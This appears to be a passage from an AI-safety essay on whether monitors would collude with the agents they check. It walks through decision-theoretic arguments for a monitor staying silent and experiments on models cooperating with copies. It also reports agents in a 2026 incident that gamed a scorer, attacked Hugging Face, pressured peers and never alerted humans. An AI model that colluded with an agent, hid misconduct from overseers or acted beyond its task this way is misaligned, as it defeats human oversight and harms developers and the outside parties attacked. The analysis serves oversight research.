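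Collusion looks more like an exchange of favours in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). In one of its experiments, three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit, competed to sell goods that had the same wholesale price for all of them. Given a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched prices to the penny when Anthropic removed every direct channel, because they could read a public board.

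The sellers could easily meet the repeated-game condition. The board shows every seller's price to the others, so the chance of noticing a betrayal is close to 100 percent. A seller that undercuts the others gains customers for one round, but they can match its price in the next. Monitors have no such board unless the principal publishes their verdicts. Anthropic notes that agents enter the market with no reputation to lose and "no colleague who remembers them". The same is generally true of monitors.

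Agents can also keep bargains they don't expect to repeat. Anthropic gave three instances of a model conflicting instructions to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language. At first they sabotaged each other, but with Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of the runs ended in a truce. In several runs, the agents agreed to a speed contest between the languages, and the losers handed over the software and abandoned their users' instructions. Only their own agreement held them to the result. In many other runs, one agent won by locking the others out. A monitor and an agent with the same disposition might honour a deal against their principal, even if they never expected to meet again.

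Agents that reason alike can also break an arrangement. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other. They all arrived at the same strategy and defected at the same time, which cut everyone's rewards. Each may have expected to exploit partners that kept cooperating, but those partners reasoned the same way and defected too.

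## Cooperation among copies that reason alike

If one of Anthropic's agents had noticed that the others reasoned as it did, it might have cooperated instead of defecting. If an agent's copies will do whatever it does, it can't exploit them, but they will cooperate if it does. Such cooperation would need no payment, promise or later meeting. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational, and a monitor has less to gain from it than the usual examples suggest.

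### The prisoner's dilemma against a twin

Suppose two players who can't communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects.

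*Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the other player is a twin. The two sit in separate rooms and know that they weigh the same considerations in the same way, but neither can influence what the other decides. A player might reason that the twin will make the same choice they do, so defecting will earn them 1 point and cooperating will earn them 3.

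The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defended this reasoning in *Metamagical Themas* (1985) and called it superrationality. A superrational player assumes that equally rational players will find the same answer to the same problem. In 1983 Hofstadter tried the payoffs above, in dollars, on twenty friends. Each made a single choice, which applied to their games with all nineteen others. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

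The philosopher David Lewis connects the dilemma to Newcomb's problem in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). In Newcomb's problem, a player can take $1,000 or leave it, and also receives $1 million only if a predictor foresaw that they would leave the thousand. Lewis describes two prisoners who can each take $1,000, and who each receive $1 million only if the other leaves the thousand, so the other prisoner takes the predictor's place. He points out that one way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of them in the same predicament and watch, and that a fellow prisoner is a replica of sorts.

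### Three ways to decide

Let *q* be the chance that the twin makes the same choice as the player. A player who follows evidential decision theory treats each possible choice as evidence about what the twin will do. Cooperating is then worth 3*q*, and defecting is worth *q* + 5(1 − *q*). The player cooperates when

3*q* > *q* + 5(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be above 5/7, or about 0.71. In Lewis's version, where the million dwarfs the thousand, 0.5005 is enough. Even a poor replica would do.

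Causal decision theory compares only what each choice would cause. The player can't influence the twin's decision, so the player treats it as fixed. Defecting then adds 2 points if the twin cooperates and 1 if the twin defects, so the player defects even when *q* is 1. Lewis agreed that it is rational to take the thousand, however alike the prisoners are, because taking it doesn't affect whether a prisoner gets the million. He still accepted that people who leave the thousand will probably get their millions.

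Leslie (1991) thought Lewis had missed the force of his own example. Leslie imagines a universe with two exactly similar halves, so that whenever he throws a stone, his double in the other half throws one too. He can't cause anything there, but if he wants a bird killed in the other half, he only has to throw a stone in his own. He calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it just as good as causing for getting things done.

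Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, gives a third account. The player asks which answer their reasoning should produce, given that everyone who reasons the same way will produce it too. Two calculators both show 4 for 2 + 2, although neither affects the other. A functional reasoner cooperates with a perfect twin, as an evidential reasoner does. The two kinds of reasoner can disagree when the match comes from something other than shared reasoning. If two models match only because both tend to pick the first option on a list, a functional reasoner wouldn't assume that its own deliberation determines what the other does.

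### Why the monitor's position is different

The twins face the same choice, and each can both give and receive, but a monitor and the agent it checks face different choices. In the earlier example of returned favours, the agent gains *b* = 10 points if the monitor stays silent, and the monitor loses *c* = 2. Suppose the two are copies, each cares only about its own score, and each runs once and then shuts down.

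If the monitor stays silent, it can infer that other monitors with the same weights are probably staying silent too. Their silence benefits the agents they are checking, but this monitor isn't one of those agents and never will be. It loses 2 points by staying silent even if *q* is 1, so it would report whether it reasons evidentially or causally.

A gift from the agent wouldn't change this. Suppose the agent leaves some trivial faults in its code, worth 5 points to the monitor, in the hope that the monitor, a copy of itself, will stay silent in return. Before reading the transcript, an evidential monitor might take its own intention to stay silent as evidence that the agent had left the gift. Once it has read the transcript, it knows whether the gift is there, so its choice gives it no further evidence. It can take the 5 points and still report, which avoids a loss of 2.

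A developer could create a real twin dilemma by having two copies review each other's work at the same time. Each copy then expects *q* × *b* − *c* from staying silent and (1 − *q*) × *b* from reporting. An evidential reasoner stays silent when

(2*q* − 1) × *b* > *c*.

With *b* = 10 and *c* = 2, *q* must be above 0.6. The condition has the same form as the one for bribery, *k* × *s* > *w*, with 2*q* − 1 in place of the fraction of a bribe that reaches the supervisor. The correlation therefore works like a bribe that loses a fifth of its value on the way if *q* is 0.9, and all of its value if *q* is 0.5.

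The developer can remove this dilemma by showing one copy's verdict to the other before the second copy decides. The second copy then knows whether the first did it a favour, so it has no evidential reason to return one.

### One policy for both roles

Silence would look better to the monitor if it could choose before it knew its role. Suppose two copies must agree on a policy before a coin toss makes one of them the agent and the other the monitor. If they agree on silence, each expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4 points per run. Each expects 0 points if they agree to report, so both prefer silence. After the toss, however, the monitor would do 2 points better by breaking the agreement and reporting.

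Updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed in 2009, is the best-known attempt to justify keeping to it. An updateless reasoner follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned its situation, even if it now knows that the policy will leave it worse off. Functional decision theory is usually classed as updateless too.

The standard test case is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor pays $10,000 to anyone who would have handed over $100 after tails. If it lands tails, the predictor asks for the $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. But anyone the predictor asks for money has already lost the toss. An evidential reasoner who updates on this keeps the $100, while an updateless reasoner pays. A self-regarding monitor considering silence is in the same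 position as someone asked for the $100.

The comparison also shows a weakness in the argument. Someone who faces many tosses collects the average, but a monitor that runs once doesn't. The 10 points that make up for its loss go to another instance, whose score it doesn't care about. Its instructions normally tell it at the start that it is a reviewer, so it is never unsure of its role and would have to give weight to a position it was never in.

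It is also unclear how much the monitor should ignore. If it ignores only the coin toss, silence is worth 4 points on average. But suppose it also ignores which of the three parties it is, including the principal, who loses 30 points when the agent cuts a corner. Silence is then worth (10 − 2 − 30)/3, or about −7 points, and the best policy is to report. If the monitor assumes that its model only ever works as a monitor, it loses 2 points in every run by staying silent. A monitor could therefore justify either silence or reporting by choosing what to ignore.

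By 2023, Dai was unsure whether the updateless approach was "even on the right track", according to a remark quoted in the online post *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct*. Dai complained that the approach had replaced one major open problem with several. An updateless monitor would have to work out what would follow if its reasoning gave a different answer, even though its weights and inputs already determine the answer it will give. There is no generally accepted method for doing this.

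A causal reasoner might reach a similar policy by committing itself in advance. A comment on Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past*, which discusses perfect, deterministic twins, considers a causal reasoner that can rewrite its own decision rule. The new rule would account for correlations that arise after the rewrite but would still ignore earlier ones. Two existing copies of a model resemble each other because of training that happened before either ran, so a causal reasoner would have no reason to rewrite itself for the sake of those copies. It might do so if the developer were about to copy it, because the change would then affect how all the copies behaved.

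### Which goals need this reasoning

Copies that share an impersonal goal can cooperate without most of this argument. The monitor that wanted an undammed river gained 8 points from the agent's success because it didn't care which of them achieved the goal. It didn't have to imagine being the agent or treat its own silence as evidence about anyone else.

Correlation still helps such copies predict each other, since an agent can consider what it would do in the monitor's place. This is consistent with causal reasoning, because the agent is using its own character to predict a separate decision.

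Two models with different impersonal goals might also cooperate because their decisions are correlated. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld considers agents that are too far apart ever to interact and want different things, but make decisions in similar ways. If one of them helps to realise the others' values when this takes little away from its own, that is evidence that the others are doing the same for its values. All of them can gain from such a trade without communicating.

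Models A and B from the earlier example, which care about a river and a forest, could make such a trade if an instance of each is reviewing the other's slanted report at the same time. If A's instance reasons evidentially, it can treat its silence as a sign that B's instance will stay silent too. Unlike when the two models returned favours, it doesn't need a shared record or a future meeting. Its role doesn't matter either, because it cares about the river and not about which instance of A protects it. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 2, measured in each model's own values, it stays silent if *q* is above 0.6.

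But here *q* is the chance that two different models decide alike. A also has to guess B's goals and believe that B is considering the same trade. If B flags whatever looks wrong, A's silence is no evidence of what B will do.

The table shows what a monitor does in each case if it knows its role, *q* is close to 1, and *b* is greater than *c*.

| What the monitor and the agent want | Causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner | Updateless reasoner |
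|---|---|---|---|
| The same impersonal goal | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Different impersonal goals, with each model reviewing the other somewhere | Reports | Silent | Silent |
| A high score for themselves | Reports | Reports | Silent |

### Correlation in favour of reporting

Correlated copies can just as easily settle on honesty. A monitor that chooses the best policy for all the copies will choose differently as the numbers change. If *c* is 15 instead of 2, each copy loses 2.5 points on average under a policy of silence, so even an updateless monitor reports.

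Correlation also increases the risk of discovery. Suppose 100 monitors are reviewing work, and the developer has a 1 percent chance of catching each one that stays silent. A monitor that considers only its own decision faces a 1 percent risk, but if it expects the other 99 to make the same choice, the chance that the developer catches at least one of them is 63 percent. If a single case would lead the developer to retrain the model, a monitor whose goal is to keep its weights in use has a much stronger reason to report.

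A monitor with some concern for the principal should count the harm in the same way. If it reasons evidentially, letting one back door pass is evidence that its copies are letting others pass, so it should weigh the harm from all of them, even if the harm from one may seem small. Reporting a back door is likewise evidence that its copies are reporting too, and agents that expect monitors to report have less reason to cheat.

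### How closely two copies' decisions match

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent based on a language model rarely meets an exact copy of itself, which would need the same underlying model at the same numerical precision, the same surrounding software and the same prompt. An agent and its monitor never have the same prompt, because the agent is told to finish a task and the monitor is told to find fault with the agent's work. One's decision may therefore be poor evidence of what the other will decide.

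Giving the agent and its monitor different prompts does less to separate one monitor from another. Two monitors may have identical instructions and differ only in the transcripts they read, so the correlation between them would not weaken much. That correlation is the one that matters when model A's monitor needs model B's monitor to stay silent, or when two copies review each other.

A high rate of agreement isn't enough, though. Suppose each copy independently stays silent in a random 80 percent of cases and knows this about itself. Two copies then match 68 percent of the time, which seems to exceed the required 60 percent. But if one of them reports, the other is still 80 percent likely to stay silent, so neither learns anything about the other's choice from its own.

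Lewis's definition of reliability accounts for this. He averages the chances of a match given each of the two choices. Here those chances are 80 percent and 20 percent, so *q* is 0.5 and one copy's choice is no evidence of the other's. The 72 percent agreement that Ballestero and colleagues found between copies in matching games therefore can't serve as an estimate of *q*. To estimate it, an experimenter would have to measure how much more often a copy stays silent when its counterpart does.

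### Programs that read each other's code

Copies could also cooperate without treating their own choices as evidence, if each could see how the other would decide. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz has players submit computer programs that can read each other's code. One such program cooperates if the other is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they both get the benefits of cooperation, while a player who submits anything else faces defection. Even a causal reasoner would willingly submit this program, because a player's choice of program affects what the other program does.

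The arrangement is fragile, since an extra space in one program ends the cooperation. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) describe a sturdier program, FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each FairBot would find it and cooperate. It is therefore provable that if the statement "both cooperate" has a proof, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, any statement for which this is provable has a proof. Each FairBot finds that proof, provided it can search for long enough, and cooperates.

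Nobody can yet prove what a language model will do by reading its weights, which are too hard to interpret. Even if a monitor could do this, it would still need something to gain, because reading code replaces the court that enforces a bargain, not the payment. Two copies that review each other's work can exchange favours, but a monitor that has only this one agent to review would need the agent to provide something else.

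*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) requires less information. The players see only a number that measures how different their policies are. Suppose both cooperate if that number is below 0.1 and defect otherwise. If one player switches to a policy of exploiting the other, the number rises and the other player defects. Again, this works for causal reasoners, because changing the policy changes the number. But the players need a number they can trust, and Kundu and colleagues note that the 2023 paper takes that number as given.

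### What models say about Newcomb's problem

Whether any of this applies to a monitor depends on how the monitor reasons. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions to test what language models understand about problems like Newcomb's and which answers they favour. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a post that summarises the results, reports that more capable models were more likely to take only the opaque box and leave the thousand dollars. It also mentions an informal test in June 2025 in which every model did so.

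The question set is now a benchmark called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with correct answers, such as what a causal reasoner would do in a given case, and 130 about the model's own attitudes. Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which again found that more capable models tended to have attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory.

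A self-regarding monitor that prefers evidential to causal reasoning would still report if it knew its role. To stay silent, it would have to be updateless, and DTBench barely tests for that. According to a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, only a few DTBench questions, such as those about counterfactual mugging, separate updateless theories from ordinary evidential reasoning.

A model's answer to Newcomb's problem may also differ from how it acts at work. It was probably trained on many arguments for taking only the opaque box, and it can repeat them without applying them when it reviews code.

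### How models play against copies

An early experiment gave mixed results. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), pairs of models played a 20-round game. In each round, each model received 10 points and could put some of them into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each point a model contributed lowered its own payoff by 0.2 and raised the other model's by 0.8, so a self-regarding evidential reasoner would contribute if *q* was above 0.625.

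The first study paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3, but falsely told some of the models that they were playing against themselves. When the instructions told both players to maximise their own points, this lie raised contributions by 2 to 3.3 points per round, which fits evidential reasoning. But when the instructions told both to put collective welfare first, the same lie lowered contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points, even though such players had every reason to contribute whether or not they reasoned alike.

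The effect also depended on the wording. In a second study, Long and Teplica rephrased the instructions, stopped repeating the opponent's name in every round and no longer asked for reasons. Among players told to maximise their own points, the differences shrank to less than 0.7 points, and two of the four models now contributed less when told they faced themselves.

In a third study, each model actually played against three copies of itself. When told this under selfish instructions, Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more, Llama 4 contributed less, and Sonnet 4 contributed about the same. All four models tested are now far less capable than the best models.

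Kundu and colleagues tested nine newer models on a one-off prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, telling each model to maximise its own points. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When they gave each model a score for how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, six of the nine always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent.

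Those figures are close to what evidential reasoning would predict. If the score is the probability that the other player makes the same choice, cooperating earns more expected points than defecting whenever the score is above 75 percent. Many models assumed instead that a player who didn't copy them would defect, which lowers the threshold to 50 percent. In their written reasoning, the models mostly explained their cooperation as the best way to maximise their own points, and seldom mentioned the other player's welfare.

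The remaining models behaved differently. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at a score of 100 percent, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of cases at a score of 80 percent, but never at 100 percent. Each cooperation rate is based on ten answers, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single rate.

Models also cooperated in response to meaningless similarity scores. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the scores even when told in the prompt that the scores came from dice rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly identified these scores as noise, but still cooperated in 25 and 67 percent of cases, respectively, when the score was 100 percent.

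When the models judged similarity themselves, they tended to overestimate it. Kundu and colleagues compared five models' answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on which the models often disagreed. With similarity scores based on this comparison, the models averaged 1.02 points in the dilemma, barely more than the 1 point for mutual defection. When each model instead read another's answers and reasoning and rated the similarity itself, the average rose to 1.62. A monitor reads this kind of material when it reviews a transcript, so it may wrongly conclude that it and the agent reason alike.

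Cooperation between models depends less on sharing a name than on expecting to make the same decision. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that they cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves. A developer therefore can't assume that using another company's model as the monitor rules out this kind of cooperation.

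Models may not need a score to cooperate. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, found that agents that planned ahead in simple social dilemmas settled into stable cooperation, where standard game theory predicts defection. They argue that such agents predict their own actions along with everything else, infer that a partner behaves as they do, and then treat their own decision to cooperate as a sign that the partner will too.

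Games in which the players have to do different things are harder. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models only that the other players ran on the same model. A score of 0 matched the players' payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium, and 1 matched the best joint outcome. Most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma. But in games that rewarded choosing differently, several smaller models scored below −0.5 because both copies kept making the same choice. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did much better.

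When a developer names one copy the agent and the other the monitor, the copies don't have to work out who takes which role. They might still struggle with anything the developer hasn't settled, such as which of two monitors should report a minor fault to make the review look thorough.

In all these games, each copy could benefit from the cooperation it offered, but a monitor that knows its role can't. A test closer to the monitor's situation would use a coin toss to decide which of two copies could give up 2 points so that the other receives 10. The experimenter would ask some copies to commit before the toss, and others only after they learned that the choice to give was theirs. Self-regarding evidential reasoners would agree to give up the points before the toss but refuse afterwards, while updateless reasoners would agree in both cases.

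The answer could also change with training. Suppose a developer has many copies of a model play the dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and reinforces whatever the higher-scoring copies did. If 80 percent of the copies cooperate, a cooperator earns 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points on average and a defector earns 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. Training therefore strengthens defection, even though the copies will earn only 1 point each once they all defect. Selection between models can have the same effect. Tewolde reports in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, died out when the CoopEval population simulation used one-off dilemmas.

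## What 1,200 cooperating agents said about their motives

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI began helping one another without being asked. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to share a message board, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

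OpenAI let three outside investigators read the agents' messages and private reasoning. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts and gives an unusually direct view of why AI instances help each other without pay.

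### One obstacle in everyone's way

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden data. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks soon found another way to get the data, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They wanted to know how the scorer worked, and many hoped to find out from Hugging Face.

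Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. The model could assign several motives to one agent.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
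| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective, or reciprocity | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100. Each agent wanted to pass its own task, but a trick that fooled the scorer would work for everyone, so an agent that found one could also help hundreds of others. Agents with separate goals can therefore act as if they shared one when a single discovery would help them all.

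If the same scorer graded both the monitor and the agent, and the agent found a way to fool that scorer that the monitor could also use, the monitor would have its own reason not to report it. The monitor would have no such reason if the principal graded it separately.

### Little trade and no obvious free-riding

A shared need doesn't explain why agents did the work themselves instead of leaving it to others. Suppose a trick is worth 100 points to each of 700 agents, and one agent's effort raises the chance of finding it by a tenth of a percentage point. On average, that agent gains 0.1 points, while the others gain almost 70 between them. If it loses 1 point by making the effort, a self-interested agent will let the others work and then use what they find.

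Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any agents that worked only on their own tasks while urging others to do generally useful work, or that tried to get others to do their tasks for them. But agents did prefer work that would help with their own tasks, and a small fraction stuck to those tasks throughout.

The absence of free-riding is less impressive if the agents gave up almost nothing by making the effort. An agent with an impossible task has little else to do with its budget. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these.

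Some agents helped others with an improper method they didn't need themselves. In Dwarkesh's interview *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, describes an agent that solved its task legitimately, then confirmed to the others that their improper method produced the same answer. Cotra thinks the overwhelming majority of agents on the board had impossible tasks, so such cases were the exception. However, at least one agent considered keeping a method to itself until it had got what it wanted, partly to stop other agents from crowding in.

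Explicit trade was a very small part of the activity. In one exchange, an agent offered to keep checking that another agent's file was still in place if that agent did the same for it, so that the files would survive if either agent crashed. Most agents posted what they had found and asked for nothing in return.

They may still have expected to benefit from a board to which everyone contributed. But the threat of losing future favours, which sustains cooperation in repeated games, was weak because any agent that found the board could read it, whether or not it had posted anything useful. The last row of the table combines reciprocity with helping peers and strengthening the collective, so at most 21 of the 100 agents mentioned reciprocity, and the true number may be much lower.

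### What the volunteers gave up

Some of the group's experiments could crash an agent's run or make its task impossible to finish. In one kind of experiment, the results reached the board only after the agent had submitted its work and shut down. One agent reasoned that it would never see the result but that helping its peers would be altruistic. Another, considering a different project, asked itself whether a peer's success would improve its own score, then noted that helping would be altruistic anyway and that it had plenty of budget left.

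Many volunteers thought they had already failed. Agents that had seen their answers by improper means called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to find the evidence in their transcripts. One such agent still had a very large budget and hesitated to end its run early, but agreed after others urged it on, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Cotra points out in the Dwarkesh interview that recruits usually had little budget left, which also made volunteering more rational.

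Giving up a run that is almost certain to fail requires very little concern for others. Suppose passing is worth 100 points and an agent estimates its chance of passing at 2 percent, so it gives up 2 expected points by ending its run. If the experiment raises the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each, they gain 300 expected points in total. The agent will volunteer if it gives another agent's points more than 1/150 of the weight it gives its own. An agent with a 50 percent chance of passing would give up 50 expected points, so it would volunteer only if it gave another agent's points more than 1/6 of the weight it gives its own.

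The smaller weight would hardly affect a monitor. In the earlier example of unpaid silence, a monitor with a goal overlap of 1/150 would gain less than 0.1 points by staying silent and lose 5.

An agent that still expected to pass was less willing to take risks. Agent 49903, which had first proposed one kind of experiment, prepared a more ambitious version to run on itself and then backed out. It put the risk of ruining its own submission at more than 10 percent, and perhaps more than 20. It also thought the result would matter only if the group's existing method failed, which it considered less than 5 percent likely.

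If 49903 had cared about 300 other agents as much as itself, it would probably have gone ahead with the experiment. Suppose the existing method had a 4 percent chance of failing, and the experiment had a 10 percent chance of then giving everyone a working alternative. The expected benefit to the others would be 0.04 × 0.1 × 300 = 1.2 tasks, while 49903 would lose about 0.2 of its own task. Based on these rough figures for a single agent, 49903 seems to have given its own task far more weight than anyone else's.

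The volunteers gave up more than they realised. OpenAI had never switched on the check they feared, so the poisoned agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. But the volunteers believed they had little to lose, and their motives depended on that belief.

### Orders and peer pressure

One agent with a large budget coordinated much of the work and sent hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that could be traced to that agent. Agents also told each other to wait or stop, and they usually obeyed.

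The coordinator had other agents recruit volunteers for the risky experiments, and some recruiters pressed hard. An agent called KAM1196A promised to take part, reasoning "We should obey collective", but later tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent replied that KAM1196A was poisoned and had nothing to lose, that the result would save hundreds, and that it should keep its promise. KAM1196A noted that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, then added "Yet continuity and fairness says go", and it appears to have gone ahead.

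Pressure also led agents to join without anyone recruiting them. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond its task, but said it was continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90 percent of them soon joined in.

Agents that gave in to pressure may have taken messages from other agents as instructions, without sharing a goal or expecting anything in return. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments. A monitor with the same training might obey a request for silence in a transcript, even if it had no preference about whether the agent succeeded. But the monitor would face only one agent, while KAM1196A faced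 a group that claimed to speak for hundreds.

### Whether the agents reasoned as copies

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were instances of a single internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the agents behaved roughly as highly correlated, intelligent followers of functional decision theory would, apart from some recruitment and peer pressure (*METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, 2026).

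The sacrifices fit this reading. Suppose 100 agents choose a policy, before the runs start, for whichever of them will have the worst prospects. If that agent volunteers, it gives up a 2 percent chance of passing, and each of the other 99 gains one percentage point. An agent that doesn't know whether it will be the one volunteering expects to lose 0.02 points and gain 0.99, so it prefers a policy of volunteering. An updateless reasoner would stick to that policy even after learning that it had the worst prospects.

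An altruist would volunteer too, so the behaviour alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. KAM1196A's final reasoning can't either, because it referred to the "expected aggregate", and both kinds of reasoner might add up the effects on everyone. The agents' wording favours altruism, because they wrote about peers, fairness and the collective. No agent in the published quotations infers from its own choice what agents like it will choose. That is weak evidence against Mowshowitz's reading, because OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only thirty passages of reasoning verbatim.

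Some agents looked for their "exact duplicates", by which they meant agents with the same task. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer thought of the first agent as a predecessor. Their shared task would have given them an obvious reason to work together even if their weights had been different.

Having the same weights probably did help the agents understand each other. They could often follow messages that seemed too terse for anyone without the context, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because similar models were working on similar tasks. Two agents also seem to have independently thought of personal mailboxes, much as copies of a model in matching games settle on the same answer.

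A better test would compare how the internal model's agents treated each other with how they treated agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. If they could tell the two apart and helped both equally, their cooperation probably wouldn't depend on being copies of the same model. It might still depend on expecting the other model to decide as they did.

### A habit from training

OpenAI trains its models to work in teams through an official collaboration tool. It believes they generalised from this and began to collaborate even without the tool. In rare cases during training, agents improvised their own channels, and training then reinforced the behaviour. This explanation requires neither altruism nor an unusual decision theory.

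The first such note OpenAI describes, dated 12 May, came from an agent that needed a missing file. It asked any other agent that found the file to upload it, and offered nothing in return. In one of the training runs that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, became much more common.

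This could explain why agents helped without working out what they would gain. An agent that had often scored well after sharing information might share out of habit and describe the habit as altruism. In Cahyono's experiment, agents likewise kept accepting each other's work after the reward for doing so had stopped. Training might also have produced a real concern for peers, so agents may have shared for both reasons. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could put agents at a disadvantage for sharing and see whether they still did it when their peers clearly had no use for the information. Continued sharing would indicate habit, since concern for peers would give agents no reason to share.

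OpenAI rewarded the model for working with teammates towards a result. This habit of cooperating matters to a developer who uses the model as both agent and monitor, because the monitor might treat the agent it audits as a teammate. The developer could make this more likely by training the model on teams in which one member reviews another's work and both share the score.

### Answers on a public wiki

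In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported that OpenAI agents had also been using public wikis as a message board. The agents were taking some kind of web research test (Willison 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). According to tbreak, the researchers found about 18,000 posts, and in June the agents started to address one another and pool their answers. On one German site, agents used 3,700 different names over six weeks (*OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*). Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers believe these agents were a separate group from the Hugging Face attackers.

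A common obstacle explains why the agents searched for a way past the scorer better than it explains why they pooled answers. An agent that has found an answer gains nothing directly by posting it. It could be doing a favour, hoping that others will post answers it needs, or following a habit from training. The posts don't show which of these reasons the agents had.

### Why none of the agents alerted a human

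An agent that sees another agent hacking a company and doesn't report it makes nearly the same choice as a monitor that stays silent. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that considered alerting humans to hacking, cheating or other unwanted activity. They found three to six, fewer than one in 200, and none of them alerted a human.

One of these agents decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Another wondered whether it could notify someone but concluded there was no user to tell. None of them looked for a way to report. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were a reasonable authority.

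The agents sometimes restrained each other. One found that it could email a researcher to ask for access to some data, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email because it would amount to social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. A third recognised the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and decided to stay out of it, but didn't alert anyone. These agents recognised misconduct and acted on their objections, but didn't take those objections to a human.

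The agents' silence is weak evidence about monitors, whose job is to report. OpenAI hadn't asked these agents to report on each other, had offered them no reward for it and had given them no obvious way to do it. They therefore lost little or nothing by staying silent. They may even have gained, since a report could have exposed an agent's own cheating and stopped the search for a trick it needed, so even an agent with no regard for its peers would have kept quiet.

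An actual monitor has instructions to report and somewhere to send the report. To test how much this matters, an experimenter could recreate the message board, give some agents a simple way to contact a human, and tell others that they must report any misconduct they see. If agents still stayed silent, it would be much harder to attribute their silence to indifference.

### The models that read the transcripts

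None of the 1,200 agents was a monitor, but AI models did a job much like a monitor's in the investigation. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, go through them and report what they found.

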